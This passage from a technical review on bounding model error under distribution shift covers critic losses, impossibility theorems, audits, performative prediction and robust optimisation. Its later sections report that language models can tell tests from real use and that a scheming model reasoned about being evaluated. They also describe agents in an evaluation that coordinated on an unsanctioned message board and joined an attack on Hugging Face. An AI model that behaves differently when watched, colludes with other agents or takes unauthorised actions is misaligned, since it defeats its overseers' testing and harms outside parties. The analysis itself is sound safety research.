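Mishra and Liu repeated most of the earlier experiments and added a dataset of online comments. For critics on logits and ordinary training, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9 to 93.4 percent. With δ = 0.01, at least 99 percent should have been valid. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. The loss of validity matters more than the tighter average when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy.

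### A flaw in how the critic is trained

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a separate problem with both methods. Counting disagreements gives no gradient to train on, so the critic minimises a smooth substitute instead. On target inputs, Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute is

log(1 + exp(s_y − average of the other scores)),

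where s_y is the score that the critic gives to h's label y. To disagree, the critic only has to give one other label a higher score, but this loss depends on the average of all the others. Marchant and colleagues prove that, with more than two classes, a critic can minimise the combined training loss perfectly and still fall short of the largest discrepancy.

With ten classes, the failure occurs where an input's source density is between about 56 and 100 percent of its target density. Suppose this ratio is constant across a region that contains 15 percent of source inputs and 20 percent of target inputs. A critic that disagreed with h throughout the region would add 5 percentage points to the discrepancy, but the critic that minimises the substitute loss agrees with h there. The resulting bound is 5 points too low, and more data or a more flexible critic would not correct it.

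Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to h's label. They state that minimising the new loss always maximises the discrepancy in the limit, but their proof appears to have a gap for more than two classes, because it assumes that q must exceed one half whenever the critic agrees with h. In the region above, the best value of q is 0.15/0.35, or 43 percent. If the critic spreads the other 57 percent evenly over nine labels, each gets about 6 percent, so the critic still predicts h's label. This critic minimises the new loss but misses the same 5 points.

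The new loss nevertheless worked better in experiments. Across 130 combinations of shift and model from Rosenfeld and Garg's benchmarks, it found the larger discrepancy in almost 80 percent of cases. For networks with domain-adversarial training, the number of invalid bounds fell from 13 to 6. Both versions still failed more often than the guarantee allowed when δ was small.

The critic can also serve as an alarm, triggered when it disagrees with h unusually often on new data. Marchant and colleagues tried this on heart-disease records with five severity levels, using the method of Tom Ginsberg and colleagues. With only 10 target records, the new loss raised the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a shifted sample triggers a stronger alarm than an unshifted one) from 0.821 to 0.908.

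They also tested the bound against an adversary who alters some of the target images, changing each colour value by at most 4/255. The adversary tries to make h misclassify them while the critic still agrees with h. The table gives some of the results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for the same classes as CIFAR-10.

| Target | Images attacked | True error | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, Marchant and colleagues' loss |
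|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0% | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 25% | 21.9% | 18.7% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50% | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pixelated | 0% | 32.0% | 47.9% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10, pixelated | 50% | 48.9% | 43.9% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-100, altered contrast | 0% | 33.0% | 94.2% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the older bound fails when the adversary alters a quarter of the images, and both bounds fail when it alters half. The new loss is safer partly because it gives higher bounds, and on CIFAR-100 its bound is vacuous. Marchant and colleagues ran each attack only once and warn against drawing strong conclusions from individual rows, but across all datasets the bounds underestimated the error more often as the share of attacked images grew. Rosenfeld and Garg justified their assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the target data to defeat the model, which is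 not true when an adversary alters the images.

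## Whether unlabelled deployment data can reveal the error

The certificates in the previous section need no target labels, but each relies on an assumption about those labels. Supporters of these methods think such assumptions are reasonable for many tasks. Sceptics object that nobody can check them against unlabelled deployment data. Several theorems support this objection, so the two sides now disagree about when to trust an unchecked assumption and when to collect labels instead.

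### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a hospital trains a two-class model on images from its old scanner and then uses it on images from a new one. The scanners differ so much that neither could produce an image the other produces. Each new image has one label in world A and the opposite label in world B. The labelled images from the old scanner and the unlabelled images from the new one are the same in both worlds.

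The model is wrong in world B exactly where it is right in world A, so if its error on the new images is e in world A, it is 1 − e in world B. Any procedure that uses only the available data gives the same certificate in both worlds. To be valid in both, that certificate must be at least the larger of e and 1 − e, which is never below one half. If e is 10 percent, for example, a certificate of 15 percent would be correct in world A but wrong in world B, where the error is 90 percent.

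Allowing the certificate to fail occasionally hardly helps. Every certificate below one half is wrong in at least one of the two worlds, so a procedure that fails with probability at most 5 percent in each world can issue one at most 10 percent of the time. If any labelling of the new images is possible, the model could get all of them wrong, so only the vacuous bound of 1 is always valid.

The covariate shift assumption does not exclude either world, because it only constrains inputs that occur in both domains, and here there are none. World B may seem far-fetched for medical images, but the reasons to reject it come from medical knowledge rather than the unlabelled images.

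### Why both the divergence and λ have to be small

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) turns this argument into theorems about three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small joint error λ. The HΔH bound shows that a small divergence and a small λ are enough together. The paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If covariate shift holds but only one of the two is assumed to be small, then for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling satisfies the assumptions but gives a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

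Their examples use threshold models, which label numbers below a cut-off positive and all others negative. To see why λ has to be small, take 2,000 points in a row. The even-numbered points are the source, all negative, and the odd-numbered points are the target. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other, so half the divergence is only 0.001. A model that always predicts "negative" has zero source error. If the target points are also negative, its target error is zero. If they are positive, its target error is 100 percent, λ is 0.999, and the HΔH bound is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, which equals the target error. The labelled source points and unlabelled target points are the same in both cases, so they can't reveal which error is the true one.

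An example shows why the divergence has to be small. The source is spread evenly between 0 and 100, with positive labels everywhere except between 97 and 99. The target lies between 99 and 100, where the two domains again use alternating points. If the target is positive, a cut-off at 100 misclassifies 2 percent of the source and none of the target. If the target is negative, a cut-off at 97 misclassifies 1 percent of the source and none of the target. So λ is at most 2 percent in both cases, but half the divergence is 0.99, and the data do not determine which cut-off is right.

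The same example shows that weighting source examples to resemble the target can increase the target error. The weights go to the positive source examples above 99, so training picks the cut-off at 100. The target error is then zero if the target is positive and 100 percent if it is negative. Training without weights picks the cut-off at 97, which reverses these errors.

The general proof works for any algorithm, however it uses the unlabelled data. For any model the algorithm outputs, the target errors in the two worlds add up to 1, so every possible sample leads to an error of at least one half in at least one of the worlds. Therefore, in at least one world, the probability of drawing a sample that leads to such an error is at least one half.

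### How much data overlap requires

With overlap, covariate shift determines the target risk in principle, but a finite sample may still reveal very little. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact condition. No algorithm can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

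√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · number of possible inputs )

examples. This holds even if the density ratio is never above 2 and a known class with a VC dimension of 1 contains a perfect model for the target. With 100 yes-or-no features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 9 × 10¹⁴ examples.

To see where the square root comes from, suppose a random half of the possible inputs is labelled positive and the rest negative. The source covers both halves evenly, and the target covers only one. Even a learner that knows all target inputs share a label can find out which label only if some target input also appears in the source sample. With 10³⁰ possible inputs and a million examples from each domain, the chance of this is about one in 10¹⁸.

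Real tasks are usually easier because similar inputs tend to have similar labels, which lets a model learn the source task. If a model errs on 2 percent of source inputs and the density ratio is at most 2, its target error is at most 4 percent, whatever the number of possible inputs. In the example with random labels, no learner can find such a model from a realistic sample. Ben-David also gives a guarantee for labelling each target input like its nearest source example, if the boundaries between classes mostly run through regions with few inputs. But the error from finite data shrinks slowly when there are many features, and with ten, halving it takes 2,048 times as many source examples.

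Unlabelled data can still be useful. Ben-David and Urner describe settings in which unlabelled target inputs can make up most of the large sample, while the labelled source sample only has to be as large as in ordinary learning.

### When the error rate is identifiable

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that estimating the accuracy of an existing model is in general no easier than training a good one. Even someone who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions single out one set of label probabilities for the target. If two labellings remain possible, a classifier that follows one of them is perfect if that labelling is correct, but makes errors if the other is.

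Covariate shift with overlap is one assumption that singles out a labelling. Another is label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. The two assumptions can give different error rates for the same data. Suppose 20 percent of a clinic's patients have a disease, and fever occurs in 90 percent of the ill and 10 percent of the healthy. A model that diagnoses the disease whenever a patient has a fever errs on 10 percent of patients. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 26 to 50 percent. Under label shift, this means that half the patients are now ill, and the error rate is still 10 percent. Under covariate shift, the probability of disease among patients with a fever, and among those without, stays the same, so the error rate rises to about 17 percent.

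If the cause is an outbreak, this is label shift. Half the patients would now be ill, and the model's error would still be 10 percent. If instead other clinics have started to refer their feverish patients, whatever the cause of the fever, this is covariate shift. The share of feverish patients who have the disease would stay at 69 percent, and the model's error would rise to 16.7 percent. The clinic's records of who has a fever fit both explanations equally well, but its staff probably know whether referrals have changed.

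Recent papers prove identification results for more complicated cases. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) allows the class proportions to change differently in each group of people. The source labels give the model's error rates for each class and group, and unlabelled target data give the new proportions. The result fails if the distribution of inputs within a class also changes.

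Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy, including their own average thresholded confidence, can work for every kind of shift. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error, then estimates target error as the share of target inputs below the same threshold. On their benchmarks, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But it would give the clinic the same estimate for an outbreak as for a change in referrals.

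A certificate only has to bound the error rate, so it is sometimes possible even when the exact rate cannot be identified. Suppose 95 percent of target inputs come from a region that the source covers well, and weighted source data show that the model errs on 2 percent of them. Under covariate shift, the target error is then at most 1.9 + 5 = 6.9 percent, even if the model is wrong on all the other inputs. The two-world argument rules out a useful certificate only when the possible labellings differ on a large share of the target.

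The same problem arises when a model outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A user may want these sets to include the true label for at least 90 percent of the inputs in every class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs two target distributions that fit the same data. In one, more than 10 percent of a class lies in a certain region, so the sets must include that class for some inputs there. In the other, including it there only makes the sets less informative.

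### Perfectly aligned features with a target error of 100 percent

Domain-adversarial training is meant to lower the target error by learning features that look the same in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which this does as much harm as possible. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are positive. A model that predicts "positive" between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect in both domains, so λ is zero.

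A feature extractor that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the positive source inputs are now above 1/2, and the positive target inputs are below it. Any model that uses this feature is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, so its source and target errors add up to 100 percent. Training to a source error of zero makes the target error 100 percent. The HΔH bound remains valid because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but the available data do not show this rise.

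A different extractor, which maps each target input x to 2 − x, would have worked perfectly. It would have aligned the domains just as well and put the positive inputs of both above 1/2. Without target labels, the training objective does not favour this extractor over the harmful one.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, describe a similar case in which the choice is between two existing features. For instance, suppose the source photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers, while the target photographs show cows on sand and camels on grass, also in equal numbers. The animal's shape and the background each predict the source labels perfectly, and each has the same distribution in both domains. A model based on shape makes no errors on the target, while one based on the background has a target error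 of 100 percent. Covariate shift holds, and shape predicts the labels perfectly in both domains, but the labelled source photographs and unlabelled target photographs are not enough to determine which feature to use.

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for all methods of this kind. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and runs from 0 to 1. If the label distributions are further apart than the feature distributions, then

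R_S + R_T ≥ ½ · (distance between label distributions − distance between feature distributions)².

Suppose 50 percent of source inputs and 90 percent of target inputs are positive. If the features are perfectly aligned, the source and target errors must add up to at least 7.3 percent. A direct argument raises this minimum to 40 percent. With aligned features, a model predicts "positive" equally often in both domains. Its error in each domain is at least the gap between that rate and the true share of positives, and the two gaps add up to at least 40 points. If the source error is 2 percent, the target error is therefore at least 38 percent.

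The lower bound is uninformative when the two domains have the same label distribution. In the shifted-interval example, half of each domain is positive, so the bound is zero even though the errors on the two domains add up to 100 percent.

Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label distributions. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then declined gradually while source accuracy kept improving. They take this as support for the theory, but it is only indirect, because the theorem covers two classes and the task has ten, and other side effects of adversarial training could cause a similar decline.

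### Assumptions that exclude one of the worlds

Testable learning is consistent with these theorems because it assumes that some model in a known class does well in both domains. In the example with 2,000 points, this assumption excludes the world where λ is 0.999, so a testable learner may accept the data and certify the model that always predicts "negative". In the example with cut-offs at 97 and 100, λ is small in both worlds, so the assumption excludes neither. The two candidate models disagree on every target input, so a sound algorithm has to reject the data.

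The assumed class can also make an extreme-looking shift harmless. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) consider a source on one quarter of a circle and a target on the opposite quarter. The domains share no inputs, but a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the centre always gives opposite points opposite labels. If the true labelling belongs to this class, the source labels determine all the target labels.

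Dong and colleagues object that worst-case theorems give too much weight to rare, difficult cases. They put a probability distribution, or prior, over possible worlds and judge a learner by its average target risk. The best learner gives each target input its most probable label given the data, and its average error depends on how uncertain the labels still are. If the hospital's worlds A and B are equally likely, no learner can have an average error below 50 percent. If world B has a 1 percent probability, a learner that follows world A's labels has an average error of 1 percent.

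In another of their examples, the unlabelled target data make it possible to determine the target labels exactly, even though the domains have no inputs in common and the HΔH-divergence has its largest possible value. The source inputs lie on a vertical line through the origin, and the target inputs lie on a separate vertical segment. Under the prior, the boundary between the classes runs from the origin through the middle of that segment. The position of the target inputs therefore gives the slope of the boundary, and the source labels show which side is positive.

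This approach replaces the worst case with a judgement about which worlds are likely. The data can never correct that judgement for worlds A and B, because both predict the same observations and the odds between them stay at their prior value however many unlabelled images the hospital collects. Kouw and Loog (2019) similarly note in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* that every guarantee they found depends on an assumed condition, so each adaptive classifier fails in some setting. An average error of 1 percent may be acceptable for sorting product reviews, but it is less reassuring if it means a 1 percent chance that a medical model is wrong about every patient.

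### Labelling a random sample of target data

A few target labels avoid the problem. If the model errs on 10 percent of the new images in world A and 90 percent in world B, ten randomly chosen labels are almost always enough to tell the worlds apart. With 1,000 random labels, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true error by the observed error plus 3.9 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The bound requires no assumption about λ, overlap or the density ratio, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network.

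The limit is tighter when errors are rare. If the model errs on 20 of the 1,000 inputs, an exact binomial calculation gives a limit of about 2.9 percent, compared with 5.9 percent from Hoeffding's inequality. If it makes no errors, the limit is 0.3 percent. But certifying an error rate below one in a million would take about three million labelled inputs with no model errors, so a labelled audit cannot rule out very rare failures at a reasonable cost.

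An audit applies only to the model the team tested and the distribution it sampled. If the team uses the same 1,000 labels to choose the best of 100 models, the allowance rises from 3.9 to about 6.2 points. If the hospital replaces its scanner again, or an adversary changes tactics after the audit, the old labels no longer represent the target. Garg and colleagues consider fresh labels too expensive in many applications, especially when the target keeps changing. That is a good reason to estimate accuracy without labels for everyday monitoring, but a weaker one where errors can be fatal. If a radiologist takes five minutes per image, 1,000 labels take about 83 hours, which is a small burden compared with using a faulty diagnostic model for a year.

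The labelled inputs also have to be a random sample. A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it grants the loan, so its labels leave out the applicants it considered most risky. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows how to identify the target risk from selectively labelled source data. The method estimates the model's expected loss for each kind of input and averages this over the target inputs. Unlike a random audit, it again has to assume covariate shift, along with other assumptions from causal inference.

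Unlabelled data can make an audit's estimate of the error rate more precise. Prediction-powered inference uses a model to predict the missing labels and a labelled sample to correct for the errors in those predictions. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to cases where the labelled and unlabelled inputs have different distributions. The analyst then has to decide which population the estimate should describe, since the error rate among people with known outcomes may differ from the rate among everyone else.

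### When experts cannot judge the output

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. If an expert provides them, a model's error is either a case where it disagrees with the expert or a case where both are wrong. So

target risk ≤ rate of disagreement with the expert + expert's error rate.

Suppose a model disagrees with a radiologist on 2 percent of 1,000 random images, and the radiologist is known to err on 5 percent. The bound on the model's error rate is 2 + 3.9 + 5 = 10.9 percent, where the 3.9 points allow for sampling error. More labels would shrink the 3.9 points but not the 5. A model that copied the radiologist's mistakes would never disagree with the radiologist, yet it would still err on 5 percent of images.

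A more reliable source can sometimes supply the expert's error rate. A biopsy can settle whether a scan showed cancer, and a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid. These labels may arrive months or years later, after the target has changed. For a task such as sorting mail, people can judge nearly every output immediately, so an audit takes little effort and is convincing.

Even a labelled sample does not resolve the two-world problem when experts cannot reliably assess the outputs, such as a long program with a hidden flaw or advice whose effects appear only after years. For example, reviewers might approve 98 percent of the programs in two worlds. In the first, they are right each time, while in the second, half of the approved programs contain a flaw that no reviewer notices. The audit gives the same result in both worlds because it measures how often reviewers object, not how often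 the programs fail.

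## Whether the distance to the deployment distribution can be measured

Every estimate of the distance between two domains requires examples from the target distribution, as does a labelled audit. Sceptics point out that a developer deciding whether to release a model often has no such examples. The first users have not typed anything yet, attackers have not studied the model, and an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) has not taken the actions that determine what it will encounter next. The theorems take the distance to the target as given, but in these cases the developer has no data to compute it from.

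### Test inputs as a stand-in for real use

Before release, developers run a model on test prompts and treat the results as evidence about real use. The test prompts are the source distribution, and real use is the target distribution. A model that can distinguish the two could in principle behave well in tests and badly after release.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models distinguish evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, which came from public sources such as shared chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five closed questions about it, such as whether a user or a grader would receive the output. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is then the probability that a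 random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the models. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

These figures imply a minimum distance. If the total variation distance between two collections is t, no classifier can distinguish them with an AUROC above 1 − (1 − t)²/2. Ignoring sampling error, an AUROC of 0.89 therefore requires t to be at least 0.53, and an AUROC of 0.76 requires at least 0.31. Half the HΔH-divergence is at least as large as these minimums if the class contains, for example, one model that always refuses harmful requests and another that refuses them only when it classifies the input as a test. For the AUROC of 0.89, the HΔH bound on the error in real use would then be above 53 percent, even for a model that made no errors in testing.

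The true distance for a particular company could be smaller or larger than the measured one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues say their public transcripts probably don't match any provider's traffic. Their evaluations lean towards short questions and their real-use agent data leans towards coding, which may make the two easier to tell apart. They asked the models directly, so the scores measure the models' ability to tell evaluations from real use. They also assumed that the models answered honestly.

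Other methods also detect a distinction between evaluation and deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the classifier at the best layer separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed.

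It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) separates recognising a test from acting on that recognition. It cites one study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had a limited effect on their behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1 percent. These results are reassuring for estimates of ordinary error rates but less so for estimates of rare failures, because a 1 percent gap is 10,000 times as large as a failure rate of one in a million.

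Developers can compare safety evaluations with deployment once they have some deployment traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often a model says it is being tested in each setting. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which covered attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without saying so, which means similar rates do not show that the distance is small.

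### Users and attackers who respond to the model

Even a perfect sample of today's users only shows how they behave with today's model. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, traffic forecasts alter traffic, and a bank that charges more to applicants with a high predicted risk may make them more likely to default. People also respond deliberately, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, mentions customers who change their financial details to get a better score from a credit model.

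The theory replaces the fixed target with a distribution map D(θ), the distribution that arises after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines the performative risk as the expected loss on that distribution:

performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, describes this as the difference from ordinary supervised learning, where the distribution does not depend on the model.

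Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a new filter misses 4 percent of it and never blocks honest mail. On current mail, its error is 2 percent. After release, 40 percent of the spam comes from senders who have reworded their messages to get past this filter, and its error rises to 21.2 percent. Since 20 percent of all mail has changed, the total variation bound is 2 + 20 = 22 percent, which is close to the actual error. But the company learns the 20 percent figure only after the spammers have reacted.

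If a company retrains its filter on the new mail, the spammers may react again. Perdomo and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a model that is optimal for the distribution that results from deploying it. A company with such a model could collect data and certify the model in the usual way, once the spammers have finished adapting.

Replaying old traffic reduces the problem for chatbots but doesn't remove it. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have the new model write another, but the user's messages still come from a conversation with the old model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found traces of this in their scores. The identity of the model that originally wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variance, and the share stayed between 8.4 and 11.3 percent when they replaced up to nine of the last messages.

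### Agents that create their own inputs

An agent's actions affect its inputs even when no person responds to them. If it deletes a file, the next directory listing will be different. The probability of a whole run is a product over its steps:

probability of the action, given everything so far × probability of the next input, given that action.

The first factor belongs to the agent and the second to its environment. Two agents in the same environment therefore have different input distributions, and a sample of one agent's runs may not represent the other's. Small differences also accumulate over a run. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of entering a situation unlike any in its tests, it will enter one in 63 percent of runs of 1,000 steps.

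An extreme case occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

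OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that read one another's messages on a message board. One agent had noted that an action was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Other agents read the board and declined to take part. The agents had created these inputs themselves, so a sample of the tasks as OpenAI had written them would not have contained the messages, and a distance computed from that sample could not have accounted for them.

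There were some warning signs before the incident. OpenAI's later review found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. An OpenAI team had also noticed message-board activity in late May. These signs could have led OpenAI to investigate earlier, but they would not have given anyone a number to put into a bound.

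After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation. It reports that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The evaluation was therefore harsher than normal use in this respect. A developer could also make the opposite mistake by testing a model with all its safeguards and then deploying it without them.

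### Density ratios for long texts

Suppose a developer does obtain samples from both distributions. For long inputs, the usual distances can still be too large to be useful, because the density ratio of a text is the product of the ratios of its tokens, each taken in context. If every token is 1.1 times as likely in the target as in the source, a text of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of

1.1^1000 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁴¹.

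The importance-weighted bound multiplies its complexity term by the largest ratio, so it would be vacuous for any dataset anyone could collect. Keeping the largest ratio at 11 for texts of this length would require a per-token ratio below about 1.0024.

Few texts have ratios near the maximum. Suppose tokens come in two equally common kinds, and the target raises the share of the first kind from 50 to 55 percent, independently at each position. The ratio is 1.1 for the first kind and 0.9 for the second. A typical target text of 1,000 tokens then has a ratio of about 150, since their ratios largely cancel out. Even so, the average squared ratio on the source is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, so 50,000 weighted source texts are equivalent to only two or three target texts, much as in the earlier Gaussian example. The total variation distance is about 0.89, because counting tokens of the first kind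 identifies the domain 94 percent of the time, even though the shift is hardly noticeable in a single sentence.

If the domains have no texts in common, the total variation distance is 1 and no finite density ratio exists. This can happen just because a company begins every prompt with the current date and no source text begins with that date. Switching to the HΔH-divergence helped with the camera's serial number, but it may not help here, because a language model's output can depend on the date.

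Comparing summaries of the texts, such as their topic and length, gives much smaller ratios. The developer then has to assume that texts with the same summary carry the same risk in both domains. That assumption may well be false for a harmful request with unusual wording.

### How many tests rule out a rare failure

As with the labelled audits described earlier, certifying a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million independent tests on target inputs without a failure. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would pass all of them only 5 percent of the time.

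If the tests are drawn from the source distribution, the number needed is multiplied by β∞. Suppose β∞ is 11 and all the failures occur on inputs that are 11 times as frequent in the target as in the source. A failure rate of one in a million in the target is then one in 11 million in the source, and ruling it out takes about 33 million tests. If even one test fails, more are needed.

| Largest density ratio β∞ | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
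|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |
| 11 | 33 million | 52 million |
| 100 | 300 million | 474 million |

The calculation assumes covariate shift and a known β∞. It also assumes that someone can recognise every failure.

The independence assumption can also fail. The 1,200 agents on the message board influenced one another, so their runs were not 1,200 separate tests. If one agent's discovery leads hundreds of others to fail in the same way, the number of groups of communicating agents matters more than the number of agents. Three million isolated runs would provide little evidence about how often a large group of agents fails together.

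### Bounding the worst case within a radius

The main reply to the sceptics is to bound the risk under the worst distribution in a set around the training data, instead of trying to identify the target distribution. The set is usually a Wasserstein ball. Training the model to minimise this worst-case risk is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

The Wasserstein distance described earlier is W₁, the first of a family with one distance for every exponent p from 1 upwards:

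W_p(P, Q) = min over matchings of ( average of distance^p )^(1/p).

A matching says which mass in P goes to which place in Q. As p goes to infinity, W_p approaches W∞, which counts only the longest move. If 1 percent of images move by 10 units and the rest stay where they are, W₁ is 0.1, W₂ is 1 and W∞ is 10. The Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution Q whose distance from the training sample P̂ is at most r, and the worst-case risk is

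R_p(r) = max over Q with W_p(Q, P̂) ≤ r of the expected loss under Q.

With W∞, no example may move further than r. If labels cannot change, the worst distribution in the ball therefore replaces each training example with its most damaging alteration within distance r. The error on this distribution is the worst-case training error from the theory of adversarial perturbations, with a ball of radius r as the perturbation set. Chu (2026) proves this equivalence in *Concave Certificates*, up to a technicality at the edge of the ball. An adversary's slight changes to every input are therefore a special case of distribution shift.

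A W₁ ball is larger than a W∞ ball of the same radius because it limits the average move rather than every move. Suppose a classifier is right on every training image, and the smallest alteration that fools it is exactly 1 unit for each image. With r = 0.1, the classifier makes no errors on any distribution in the W∞ ball. In the W₁ ball, the worst case is to move 10 percent of the images by 1 unit and leave the rest unchanged, which is an average move of 0.1 and gives an error of 10 percent.

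The usual way to bound R_p(r) is to add r times the steepest rate at which the loss can change to the training loss. With a training loss of 0.05, a steepest rate of 2 and r = 0.1, the bound is 0.25. This fails for 0-1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no steepest rate. Chu's certificate instead uses a growth curve, which gives, for each distance t, the largest increase in loss on any training example that moves by at most t. The certificate takes the height at r of the lowest concave curve that lies above the growth curve. The curve must be concave because the worst distribution can move some examples far and others not at all. In the example, the growth curve is 0 up to a distance of 1 and 1 beyond it. The lowest concave curve above it rises in a straight line from 0 at distance 0 to 1 at distance 1, so its height at r = 0.1 is 0.1, which is exactly the worst-case error.

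The certificate can be far above the true worst-case error when one training example is much easier to fool than the rest. If an alteration of length 0.01 fools the classifier on just one of 60,000 images, the growth curve jumps to 1 at 0.01 and the certificate at r = 0.1 is 1, though the true worst-case error is still about 10 percent. For neural networks, where the exact curve is too hard to compute, Chu derives a looser curve layer by layer. In a regression experiment on real data, this curve gave tighter limits than the steepest rate did.

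The worst-case risk bounds the target risk only if the target distribution lies inside the ball. The ball is centred on the training sample, so when the data have many features, it may not contain even the source distribution. For general distributions, the distance between a sample and its source shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n examples with d features. With 20 features, halving that distance takes about a million times as many examples.

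Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, avoid this slow rate by bounding the excess loss on a particular target. Their bound for a model trained with DRO has the form

excess target loss ≤ L × (distance from the ball to the target) + penalty(r) + remainder.

L is the maximum rate of change of the loss. The remainder contains sampling error and a term for the difference between the lowest losses achievable on source and target. Suppose the target is at distance 0.5 from the source and L is 2. With ordinary training, this distance contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the bound. Training over a ball of radius r = 0.2 around the source leaves a distance of 0.3, which contributes 0.6, but the penalty for caution is higher. A small radius may leave the target outside the ball, and a large one trains the model for shifts that never happen.

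They also analyse robust satisficing, which does not use a radius. The user states an acceptable loss, and training makes the loss beyond that level grow as slowly as possible with distance. In their comparison, DRO does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the size has been badly underestimated, for instance when a company expects demand for a product to rise but does not know by how much. Both methods need some information about the shift, and Li, Mao and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any.

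Even with a bound that holds for every distribution within distance r of the training distribution, it is still difficult to choose r. A hospital that chooses r = 0.2 gets a correct bound for every distribution within that distance. If the new scanner's images are at distance 0.5, the bound does not apply to them, and the hospital cannot measure that distance without images from the new scanner.

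Past shifts can sometimes supply a radius. Suppose the hospital has measured the distances for ten earlier scanners and uses the largest as r. If the next scanner is like a random draw from the same population, the chance that it lies further away than all ten is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. With 19 earlier scanners, the chance would be 5 percent. This argument is reasonable for scanners, but it doesn't work for attackers, who can look for shifts larger than any in the record, or for a new kind of agent that has no record.

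### A transport bound that data can estimate

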